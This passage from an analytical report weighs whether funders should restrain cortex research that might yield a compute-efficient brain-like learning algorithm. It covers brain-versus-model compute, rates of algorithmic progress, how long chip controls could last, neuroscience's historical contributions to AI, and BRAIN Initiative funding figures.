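Brains and machines also differ in how much computation training takes relative to later work. Byrnes observes that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about twenty times the computation that the engineer's brain then does in a year of work. For AI, he cites an estimate that the same ratio is several hundred million. He has no good explanation for the difference and expects brain-like AI to have the human ratio. Twenty years at 10^14 FLOP per second is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take one RTX 4090 24 years at its peak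 speed. With the extra hundredfold saving, it would take three months. So the claim in *Foom & Doom 1* that one gaming card could train such an AI from scratch is practical only with that saving, which he doesn't justify, or a similar one.

A commenter under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that gaming cards reach their top speed only when multiplying large, full grids of numbers, whereas few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment. Cannell told Byrnes that training would take about a thousand cards because of the memory needed. Byrnes had estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of learned information. He raised that to 100 gigabytes in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. Although the new figure exceeds the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090, he kept his headline odds.

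The difference between Byrnes's figure and Carlsmith's central one matters less to governments than it seems, because neither 29 chips nor 290 would stand out among the millions in use. Byrnes adds that even if training needed a huge cluster, the finished model would eventually leak, and anyone with a gaming card could then run it. A much more important question is whether a machine can learn with the amount of computation a brain does in a lifetime, which counting synapses can't answer.

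### A child's words and a model's

Words are easier to count. A child who hears 23,000 words a day has heard 100 million by the age of twelve. The training set in the earlier example has ten trillion tokens, 100,000 times as many.

At an estimated 10^15 FLOP per second, a child's brain performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in twelve years, or 4 × 10^15 for every word the child hears. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP on ten trillion tokens uses 10^13 FLOP per token. The brain therefore does about four hundred times as much computation per word as the model does per token. Much of the brain's computation goes to seeing, moving and everything else a child does, but the comparison suggests that the brain may need less data partly because it does more computation.

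The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition since 2023, tests how much a machine can learn from roughly as many words as a child encounters. It aims to make training cheaper and to produce better models of how children learn. Its two main tracks have limits of 10 million and 100 million words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, 2026). According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first corpora resembled what a child might encounter, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a further track in English, Dutch and Chinese for this year's round. Chinese now also has its own competition (*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, 2026).

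Entrants have done surprisingly well. The organizers reported that the first round's winning models outscored models trained on trillions of words. But many of the tests concern grammar, which is very different from what people now use LLMs for. One of them, BLiMP, checks whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair. The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track on language tasks was trained to fill in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. Other strong entries combined filling in gaps with predicting the next word. Engineers made these changes to ordinary language models without needing a theory of the cortex.

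As *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes, the standard tracks let a model read its corpus ten times but set no limit on computation. Entrants can therefore use more computation to make up for limited data, and in the 2024 round the organizers found that entries which did more computation tended to score higher. Even so, a model with 100 million parameters that reads 100 million words ten times uses only about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, around a millionth of what a child's brain does in twelve years. The challenge therefore hasn't shown how much a machine could learn from as many words as a child hears if it used as much computation as a child's brain, and it can't rule out that this much computation would close a large part of the gap in data.

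### Evolution, sight and touch

The comparison may also understate how efficiently machines learn relative to brains. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a language model starts from random numbers, so perhaps the child's total experience should include its ancestors' lifetimes.

But evolution had to pass on its results through the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, while a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes. The genome is too small to hold an LLM's worth of knowledge, but it has plenty of room for a good learning algorithm and a set of innate drives. Byrnes thinks the part that matters for intelligence amounts to settings and wiring patterns that a small team could work out by trial and error. If he is wrong, and the genome holds a great deal of intricate design,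 then developers who had to search for that design would need far more than 10^24 FLOP. Neuroscientists could spare them the search if they could work out the design by studying the brain. Counting evolution as part of the brain's training therefore makes today's AI look less wasteful, but it also makes brain research more useful to developers, which gives funders who fear the algorithm more reason to worry.

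Children also take in data through their eyes. Each optic nerve has about a million fibers, and if each fiber carries ten bits a second, two eyes deliver about 5 × 10^15 bits over twelve years of waking life. By this count, a child receives about thirty times as much data as a language model trained on ten trillion tokens of about 17 bits each.

Most of those bits are repetitive, since one second of a room looks much like the next. Children born blind learn to talk and reason without any of them, although they still touch things, move around and get answers when they ask questions. Attempts to give small language models some of these advantages have had little success so far. No entry in the 2024 BabyLM track that added images beat the organizers' baseline models. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither training with conversations nor rewards modeled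 on child development were enough to make a small model communicative. These failures don't show that sight and touch are unimportant, because captioned pictures provide much less than a child's experience does. The hundred-thousandfold gap is real for words, but nobody knows how much of it comes from a better learning algorithm and how much from everything else a child has.

### How fast machine learning is improving

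If ordinary AI research makes training cheap enough soon, restraint in neuroscience will protect chip controls for only a short time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They first used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

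capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where ln is the natural logarithm, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, because Meta trained each generation by one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To hold capability constant while b rises by that much, ln(training compute) has to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, and e^1.77 is roughly 6.

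The weak point is k, the yearly saving factor. Estimates range from 1 (no saving) to 50, with the LLaMA 2 models alone giving 4 and the LLaMA 3.1 models 20. Ho and colleagues got about 9 when they tracked the most efficient models rather than the most capable.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety group MIRI, gives a higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, against about threefold in an older study of 2012 to 2023. "Catch-up" means reaching a capability that somebody else has already reached. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version objected that a few models drive the result, mainly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous computation to make up for inefficient methods. That is a good reason not to treat 60-fold as the general rate, but a regulator who worries about imitators still needs to know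 that a wasteful first model can have a successor that needs much less computation. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.8 million on more powerful chips.

Anthropic's disclosure is consistent with a high rate of efficiency improvement but can't confirm it, because Kaplan and McCandlish reported how much computation recent models took but not how much the same capability would have taken a year earlier. According to IT之家, McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs barely grow.

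### What the sixfold figure measures

Byrnes disputes the usual reading of these rates. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, he argues that better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, a gain of about 30% a year. His estimate excludes the Transformer, the network design that replaced the older LSTM around 2018 and now underlies nearly all LLMs. He attributes the other gains to better data, methods that let models handle longer texts, and fitting the software to the chips. Gains from fitting software to chips are limited because a chip can't run above full capacity.

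He relies largely on Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of those years in small models and could account for less than a tenfold saving. According to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, most of the remainder comes from innovations that save more as training runs get bigger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. If a company adopted this technique and then only built larger models, its measured efficiency would keep rising without any new invention.

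A group with a few servers would therefore get less out of the same techniques than a large company does. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this dependence on scale as moderate evidence that limiting research on algorithms won't work unless somebody limits computation as well.

Two smaller comparisons support a lower rate. Byrnes points to nanochat, a program that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for about $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for the original. He divides that 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for fitting software to chips and 8 for better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every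 combination of each year's public methods and public data. At 10^19 FLOP, data improvements between 2019 and 2025 reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and model improvements reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined reduction is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes better data and calls the term a bit of a misnomer. A reader of an earlier version of Byrnes's post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, argued that training after the main run should count too, since it can let a smaller model match a larger one that hasn't had it. The scores that Ho and colleagues used reflect such training, but Patel and Han's experiments leave it out. The broader definition is the useful one for chip controls, because a developer who needs fewer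 chips is harder to find, regardless of what reduced the need.

Byrnes also separates the causes because they bear on how long Greenblatt's period of inefficient early versions would last. If LLM developers quickly reached an efficient algorithm and had little left to gain, developers of brain-like AI might do the same, and the period would be short. But Byrnes considers the analogy weak evidence and says he has no experience training LLMs.

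### How long chip controls could last

If the compute needed for training falls by the same factor each year, closing a gap takes ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly factor) years. At sixfold a year, a thousandfold gap closes in 6.91 ÷ 1.79, or about 3.9 years, and a hundred-thousandfold gap in about 6.4 years. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, closing the thousandfold gap would reduce the hardware needed to the 29 chips of the earlier example, and closing the hundred-thousandfold gap would reduce it to a single H100 running for a month.

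| Yearly saving | Hundredfold gap | Thousandfold gap | Hundred-thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Patel and Han's small models) | 7.2 years | 10.8 years | 17.9 years |
| 3 (older estimate, 2012–2023) | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 16 (low end of MIRI's range) | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |

The hundredfold column shows the ratio between a 10^26 FLOP training run and Carlsmith's central estimate of the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. If that estimate and the rate of sixfold a year are both right, LLM developers will save as much computation in under three years as they would by matching the brain's efficiency today.

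The last column is the least reliable. Ho and colleagues assume the same saving at every scale because they lack the data to test it, and a trend measured in the largest runs could stall well before it reaches a single chip. Gains from better data may also run out. Patel and Han point out that nobody is producing another internet and that filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much, though they see no sign yet that progress is stalling. Models trained with little compute often learn from the outputs of models trained with far more, so part of the saving depends on somebody else's large cluster. The rate could instead rise if AI takes over more of the research, as McCandlish expects.

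The rates in the table measure computation, so they also don't forecast when models will learn from as few words as a child. Developers have often saved computation by using more data. GPT-2 trained on about 9 billion tokens, or as many words as ninety children hear growing up. A model trained on ten trillion tokens has read as many words as a hundred thousand children hear. The gap in data therefore grew about a thousandfold while the computation needed for a given capability fell. Patel and Han report that developers now train leading models on up to a hundred times more text than would minimize the cost of training, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. If text becomes scarce, sample efficiency will be worth far more to companies than it has been, and several start-ups that promise large data savings are counting on this.

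The times in the table start when somebody first reaches a capability. If a dangerous ability first appears in a training run of 10^27 operations, and the compute needed falls sixfold a year, it would fall below the American threshold after about 1.3 years, below the European one after 2.6, and within reach of 29 chips after 5.1. Until then, chip controls would still affect who gets the ability first and how much time everyone else has to prepare. The strongest models may also start above 10^26 operations. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov supposed that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and guessed that methods from later in 2026 could match it with a third of that.

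Instead of limiting operations, developers could limit pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on such limits. Kaplan is interested but sees drawbacks, including that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns afterward. A loss limit could cover an efficient language model that a limit on operations would miss. It would be of little use for a brain-like learner that doesn't train by predicting text, because its developers would have no comparable loss to report.

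The cortex team asked for five years of funding. If ordinary work on language models cut the number of operations needed sixfold a year, four servers could do what now takes 10^26 operations more than a year before the grant ended. If the reduction were 1.9-fold a year, that wouldn't happen until late 2037, and governments could lose almost six years of control if the team made a discovery at the end of the grant.

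## The record of what neuroscience has given AI

The cortex team's chance of making such a discovery depends partly on how often findings about brains have led to working algorithms. Scientists who want more money for brain-inspired AI say this has happened many times. In their 2026 roadmap, Zador and colleagues write that engineers built each major leap in AI from a specific finding in neuroscience. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) compared two of the favorite examples with the original papers. He concluded that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas had mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

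Neuroscience's oldest contribution to AI is undisputed. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a device that is either on or off, and argued that networks of such devices can do simple calculations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) says they accidentally laid the foundation of AI. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* recounts that theirs was the only paper John von Neumann cited when he outlined the modern digital computer two years later. Since counting this kind of influence would make every modern computer brain-inspired, a funder needs to know more specifically whether detailed findings of the kind the cortex team would produce have given engineers algorithms they would otherwise have lacked.

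### Four ideas and where they came from

Convolutional networks, which made computers good at recognizing images in the 2010s, are the strongest example of neuroscience contributing to AI. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that each neuron they recorded in the visual cortex of cats responded to light in one small part of the visual field. They later described other neurons that seemed to combine these responses. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with layers arranged in a similar way in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun's group trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits.

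The engineers added their own assumption, that a convolutional network can detect a pattern anywhere in an image by sliding the same small filter across it. A 5-by-5-pixel filter has 25 numbers to learn. It fits in 576 positions in a 28-by-28-pixel image, so a network with a separate filter for each position would have to learn 14,400 numbers. Gershman points out that Hubel and Wiesel's own data contradict this assumption, because the neurons they recorded differed in shape and layout, and the areas they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. The engineers greatly reduced what the network had to learn by departing from the biology.

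Temporal-difference learning is a way to learn from rewards that arrive late. A program keeps a running prediction of how much reward lies ahead and corrects it at each step by

error = reward just received + new prediction − old prediction

With temporal-difference learning, a game-playing program can learn from a move that suddenly improves its prospects, without waiting for the game to end. Most versions also give less weight to distant rewards. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the method in the 1980s, when they were also modeling how animals learn to expect food after a signal. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and others showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the method's prediction error. The neurons fire when unexpected juice arrives. After training, they fire at the light that predicts the juice, and they go quiet for a moment if the juice doesn't come.

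Zador, Escola and colleagues say in their 27-author manifesto, *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), that animal behavior and neural activity directly inspired this kind of learning. Animal behavior did play a part, but the dates don't support the claim that it inspired the method directly, or that neural activity did. Gershman compares Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on animal conditioning with their 1990 chapter. Both rely on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter uses temporal-difference learning. In between, the two had worked out the structure of the problem as engineers. The dopamine findings came later still, and even the 2026 roadmap describes Sutton and Barto's work as independent of them. Gershman thinks such agreement between the brain and an algorithm is useful in another way, because it gives engineers some reason to think the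 algorithm is on the right track.

Replay, in which a program stores its past experiences and trains on them again, is a better candidate for a learning method taken from neural recordings. The Picower Institute, a neuroscience center at MIT, reports that Matthew Botvinick of Google DeepMind credited the institute's research on replay in the hippocampus with directly influencing such programs. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had published a version by 1992, two years before the best-known report of replay in sleeping rats. Later engineers may have adopted the method because of the neuroscience, but the first version didn't come from it.

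Nearly all of today's AI depends on backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to shift each parameter after a wrong prediction. It starts with the error at the output and works backward through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. Mathematicians and engineers had derived it by the 1970s. It became popular after 1986, when the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, showed what it could do in neural networks. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* fairly gives joint credit to psychologists and computer scientists, but none of them found the procedure in a brain. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain could run it, because each neuron would need an error signal that depends on the strengths of connections further along, and neurons have no obvious way to get that information.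 Some have since looked for approximate versions in the cortex.

Attention is the main operation in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. For each word, the network calculates how relevant every earlier word is and blends in information from the most relevant ones. Researchers introduced attention in 2014 to help translation programs with long sentences, which earlier designs had to compress into a single list of numbers. The 2022 manifesto calls such networks "loosely inspired" by attention in the brain. The roadmap makes the stronger claim that they draw on a principle of the cortex, which is that a brain has to allocate its processing selectively. That principle is general enough to apply to systems other than brains, and it doesn't explain how to build a transformer. Anthony Zador, the first author of both documents, conceded in an interview with The Transmitter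 (2024) that transformers are "almost a counter-example" to the successes of NeuroAI.

Most comparisons between transformers and the brain came after transformers succeeded. *Brain-AI convergence*, published in June 2026, likens the attention mechanism in transformers to processing in the neocortex. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, lists attention among the ideas that neuroscientists could take from machine learning.

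The cortex team is looking for a learning procedure. Two of these four ideas, backpropagation and temporal-difference learning, are learning procedures, and neither came from recordings of neurons. Convolutional networks did benefit from recordings, but engineers took from them a way to arrange a network. This makes the team's success look less likely, though two cases are very few. The limits of the instruments may partly explain why recordings produced neither procedure. In 1959, an electrode in a cat's brain could show what a neuron responded to, but nobody could watch thousands of synapses change as an animal learned.

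Convolutional networks also came long after the neuroscience that inspired them. Hubel and Wiesel's first paper came out 21 years before Fukushima's network and 30 years before LeCun's. Zador, Escola and colleagues suggest that a shortage of researchers trained in both fields might explain this delay, and they acknowledge that AI often borrows from findings that are decades old. If the cortex team published its main finding at the end of a five-year grant and engineers needed another 21 years to use it, the algorithm would arrive in about 2052, later than the 5 to 25 years that Byrnes guessed in 2025.

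### What citations show

People remember these four examples because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how much the two fields usually borrow from each other. Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra studied that borrowing through citations. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), he reports that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte concludes that the mechanisms behind AI's recent achievements owe surprisingly little to neuroscience.

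The finding about classical concepts matters most to a foundation, because every AI developer can already use a concept that has been in textbooks for forty years, whatever the foundation decides about the cortex application. If AI developers take mostly old ideas from neuroscience, refusing to fund new ones would do little to slow AI.

Two commentaries on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page argue that Duarte's method makes the influence look too small. One points out that people also carry ideas between the fields, and recommends tracing the history through those who moved from one to the other. This objection is sound. Demis Hassabis, for example, earned a doctorate in neuroscience before he co-founded DeepMind, and reference lists don't record the ideas he brought with him. Citations also miss ideas that have become standard, since an engineer who uses a convolutional network today has no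 need to cite Hubel and Wiesel.

The other commentary observes that the absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising, and that many design choices in current AI tools resemble supposed properties of the brain. This evidence is weaker, because a rising number of papers doesn't show that any of them improved a widely used model, and the dopamine story shows that two fields can reach the same idea separately. An essay in The Transmitter notes that machine-learning researchers often independently invent tools similar to those of neuroscience.

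Citation counts can also exaggerate neuroscience's influence on AI. An author may mention the brain in an introduction to make a mathematical idea easier to grasp, and the count would include that mention as evidence of influence.

### A hundred-million-dollar test

The nearest precedent for the cortex team's project is MICrONS, short for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2016 and spent about $100 million on it. IARPA wanted to work out the cortex's algorithms from its wiring and activity and use them to improve machine learning.

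Researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse while it watched videos. They then cut a cubic millimeter of the same tissue into very thin slices, photographed the slices with electron microscopes, and used AI to trace the wiring through them. The resulting map, described in a set of papers in 2025, contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. It shows that neurons with similar responses connect to each other more often than their positions alone would predict.

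AI gained much less. One group trained image classifiers to represent pictures more like the mouse's visual cortex does, and these classifiers handled noisy images better than ordinary ones. But the program produced no learning algorithm that AI developers have adopted.

Ankit Patel of Baylor College of Medicine, who took part, has asked why it didn't do more. In *Neuroscience → AI*, his slides for a workshop of the US National Academies, Patel (2023) distinguishes the ideas neuroscience can offer, which engineers can test cheaply on a computer, from experiments on brains, which are expensive. He sees little sign that these experiments help anyone build large AI models, which seem to need mostly more data and computation. He recalls "jaw-dropping claims" on grant panels and thinks funders should be far more skeptical of any expensive experiment whose applicants promise advances in AI. He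 also gives an example of a discovery that went from AI to neuroscience. Researchers found units in artificial networks that detect a change from fine to coarse detail in an image, and only later saw neurons in the mouse visual cortex that do the same.

MICrONS is weaker evidence against the cortex team than its budget suggests. A wiring map shows the tissue at a single moment, after the animal has learned, so it can't directly show the rule by which synapses change. Patel also made his complaint before the main papers came out. If engineers take as long to use the 2025 map as Fukushima took to use Hubel and Wiesel's work, they will use it in 2046. The project does show that a funder can buy a very detailed description of the cortex without getting an algorithm.

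If Patel is right, a foundation that rejects the cortex application gives up little AI progress but also gains little safety. Patel recommends that theorists instead study very simple artificial networks until they understand how learning works, and the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) records his view that such models can provide insight into both brains and machines. One aim in his slides is a new class of learning algorithms that don't use backpropagation. Byrnes considers work on toy models the most dangerous part of the field, so a funder that moved money from animal experiments to simple models could speed up the discovery it meant to delay.

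### Why the future might differ from the record

Defenders of NeuroAI can accept most of this history and still expect a breakthrough, because neuroscientists have far better instruments than they used to. In the roadmap, Zador and colleagues point to the complete wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, probes that record from tens of thousands of neurons at once, and methods for switching chosen cell types on and off with light. The last matters most for finding a learning algorithm, because neuroscientists can silence one type of cell while an animal learns and test what it contributes. Neither Hubel and Wiesel's work nor the MICrONS map could provide such a test.

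They also argue that scaling up an existing design has never produced the next one. They write that industry scaled ideas from academic research, and that most of those ideas drew on neuroscience. This account fits convolutional networks but not the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 partly because it makes better use of parallel chips than the designs it replaced.

The 2022 manifesto also argues from evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve the ability to move around and cope with surprises, while abstract thought is very recent. Zador, Escola and colleagues conclude that most of the work of building general AI is matching the abilities of animals, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build dams as a real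 one does. AI has since developed in the opposite order. Language models now help to prove famous theorems, while according to the roadmap no robot can make an omelet in an unfamiliar kitchen. Studying animal brains may still show how to learn from little data.

The best-known argument on the other side is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Sutton that Patel quotes at length. Sutton observes that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from someone who uses a general method with much more computation. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs that relied on human ideas about strategy. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

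Sutton's essay is a strong argument against copying the detailed wiring of the visual cortex into a machine, but a much weaker one against the project Byrnes fears. A procedure by which the cortex learns almost anything would be a general learning method, and if it also improved with more computation, Sutton's argument would support it. Sutton's career fits this reading, since he began with animal learning and arrived at an algorithm that contains no facts about animals.

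Other skeptics see a modest role for neuroscience in AI. In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, a published conversation from 2022, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou says that neuroscience findings are very hard to turn into effective algorithms and that the benefit is often marginal. He thinks engineers can get ideas about what to try from neuroscience but need mathematics to work out how. Even an idea about what to try could help a developer who didn't know where to look, and no funder could stop it from spreading.

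David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist and one of the manifesto's 27 authors, saw the two fields diverge during almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) introduces his account of the split by suggesting that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while the brain may still hold undiscovered lessons for AI in the long term. The notes to a podcast interview with him, *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me*, raise the possibility that AI is locked into transformers and the graphics chips that run them, and that studying the brain may be the only way out.

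If that lock-in is real, some of neuroscience's apparent failures in AI could be due to the available hardware rather than to how well the methods learn. A method in which few neurons are active at any moment, for example, could need fewer operations and still run slowly on graphics chips, and a company would then drop it because it was slow. But an algorithm that runs badly on existing chips is less dangerous at first, because its developers would have no hardware overhang to exploit.

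### When AI systems do the research

An AI might find the algorithm before the team studying the cortex does. McCandlish expects AI to do a growing share of algorithms research, and Alpöge's work with Claude shows how much a model can already contribute to a hard math problem. Neither is evidence that an AI could discover how the cortex learns.

A long project is also much harder than a single task. Suppose an AI agent succeeds at half of the research tasks it attempts, and a project needs ten successes in a row. If failures were independent and nobody repaired them, the project would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. But an agent can repeat a failed step if it can tell that the step failed.

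The search for a learning algorithm suits this kind of worker fairly well. An AI could read the existing papers on the brain, turn each theory of the cortex into a program, train a small model with it, and keep the theories whose models learn from less data. No human laboratory has tested the neuroscience literature this way. A training run the size of a BabyLM entry, about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, takes an H100 roughly 25 minutes at the speed assumed earlier, so a company that set aside a thousand H100s could run about 58,000 such tests a day. Testing the dozens of contradictory theories of the cortex that Byrnes mentions would take minutes, so most of the time would go to variations on them.

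The small tests would miss a method that, like the technique in Davidson's example, helps only in large runs, and they might miss one that learns well only in a body that can act on its surroundings. The papers may also lack necessary facts, such as how several kinds of synapse change together while an animal learns. Neuroscientists increasingly train AI models to predict brain activity, but according to an essay in The Transmitter, such a model can be as hard to understand as the brain it imitates. A developer wouldn't mind that if the model worked, but a model of this kind reproduces how trained neurons respond and needn't contain the procedure that trained them.

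So the effect on the case for restraint depends on whether the published papers already contain enough for an AI to find the algorithm without the cortex team. If they do, refusing the grant achieves nothing. If one crucial measurement is missing, the grant matters more than it would have in the past, because an AI could turn the new result into a working program within weeks, rather than the 21 years engineers once needed. Byrnes seems closer to the first view, since he expects developers to draw quickly on existing papers once they have the broad outline. A funder who shares his fears therefore has a reason to doubt that refusing grants would help much.

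An AI might also find an efficient algorithm without help from biology. Three of the four historical ideas needed no recordings of neurons, and machine-learning researchers have been making training more efficient for years without such recordings. AI agents already work on training efficiency every day, but they would work on theories of the cortex only if someone deliberately set up a project to do so.

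### Putting a number on it

The worked example of costs and benefits used a placeholder of 50% for the chance that brain research would be what finds a compute-light algorithm, if one exists and no other route reaches superintelligence first. The record gives some basis for replacing it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. One of the four ideas clearly depended on recordings of neurons, which gives 2 ÷ 6, or a third. Neither of the two learning procedures did, which gives 1 ÷ 4, or a quarter.

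The rule assumes that the next discovery is drawn from the same population as the past ones, which is questionable here. Advocates of NeuroAI chose the examples, and they left out many useful ideas that have no connection with brains, so the estimate may be too high. But the algorithm at issue supposedly already exists in the cortex, so people who study the cortex should have a better chance of finding it than they had of inventing the transformer.

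Duarte's citations don't help much with this problem, because they show how ideas usually flow, and a single paper could matter more than all the others. Expert forecasts are not much better. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, revisited a 2014 book in which leading neuroscientists described where their field was going. Neuroscientists have since built many of the tools the book called for, sometimes using methods it hadn't proposed, but Mineault concludes that people are very bad at predicting technologies that improve exponentially.

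The value of restraint depends on how likely brain research is to be what finds the algorithm, as even a rough estimate can show. With the other inputs from the column closer to Byrnes, lowering that probability from a half to a quarter cuts the net benefit of restraint from $20 billion to $5 billion, and restraint stops being worthwhile below one in six. With the inputs closer to Greenblatt, restraint loses money even if brain research is certain to be what finds the algorithm. Restraint also can delay only discoveries that need results nobody has published yet. If an AI could make half of brain research's potential discoveries from existing papers, the relevant probability would fall from a quarter to an eighth, and restraint would lose $2.5 billion even with the inputs closer to Byrnes.

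## Funding records: who pays for brain-inspired learning research

In the first half of 2026, three start-ups that use the brain as a model for AI raised $705 million. The US government's BRAIN Initiative had $429 million for all of fiscal year 2026 and spends little of its money on learning algorithms. A funder who declines an application for cortex research now controls a smaller part of the search for an efficient learning algorithm than it would have a few years ago.

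### Public money

The BRAIN Initiative is a program of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which provides most US government funding for medical research. Congress gives the program base funding each year, and the 21st Century Cures Act added to it from 2017 to 2026. Congress fixed the added amounts in 2016, and *NIH Budget Developments* (Shapiro, 2017) lists them.

| Fiscal year | Total ($ million) | Of which Cures Act ($ million) |
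|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 46 | – |
| 2015 | about 80 | – |
| 2016 | 150 | – |
| 2017 | 260 | 10 |
| 2018 | 400 | 86 |
| 2019 | 424 | 115 |
| 2020 | 500 | 140 |
| 2021 | 560 | 100 |
| 2022 | 620 | 152 |
| 2023 | 680 | 450 |
| 2024 | 402 | 172 |
| 2025 | 321 | 91 |
| 2026 | 429 | 195 |

The 2014 total covers only the first grants and comes from the Kavli Foundation's *BRAIN Initiative Press Conference*. The 2016 total comes from CenterWatch's *NIH nearly doubles investment in BRAIN Initiative research* (2016), and the 2015 estimate is based on that article's headline. The figures for 2017 and 2018 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Congress's Recently-Passed Budget Bill*, and the 2019 figure comes from the National Institute of Mental Health's *New BRAIN Initiative Awards Accelerate Neuroscience Discoveries*. The program's director, John Ngai, is the source for 2020 and 2021. The figures for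 2022 to 2025 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and the 2026 figure comes from the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill*.

The 40% fall in funding in 2024 was unrelated to AI. Congress cut base funding by $238 million in 2023, when the Cures Act money peaked, and didn't restore it when that money fell a year later. Miller, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *The BRAIN Initiative* that the program then stopped taking new applications for its Targeted BRAIN Circuits Projects, which paid for research on how neural circuits work. The cortex team might well have applied there. A public funder can evidently close a line of grants within about a year, and in this case Congress only had to keep base funding at its reduced level.

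The team could still have applied elsewhere at NIH. *Establishing a baseline* (Mesa, 2025) reports that NIH spent $10.5 billion on neuroscience-related projects in 2024. BRAIN accounted for about 4% of that, and its share may shrink further because the Cures Act money ended with the 2026 fiscal year. Without more base funding, the program would have about $234 million. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organizations asked for $468 million.

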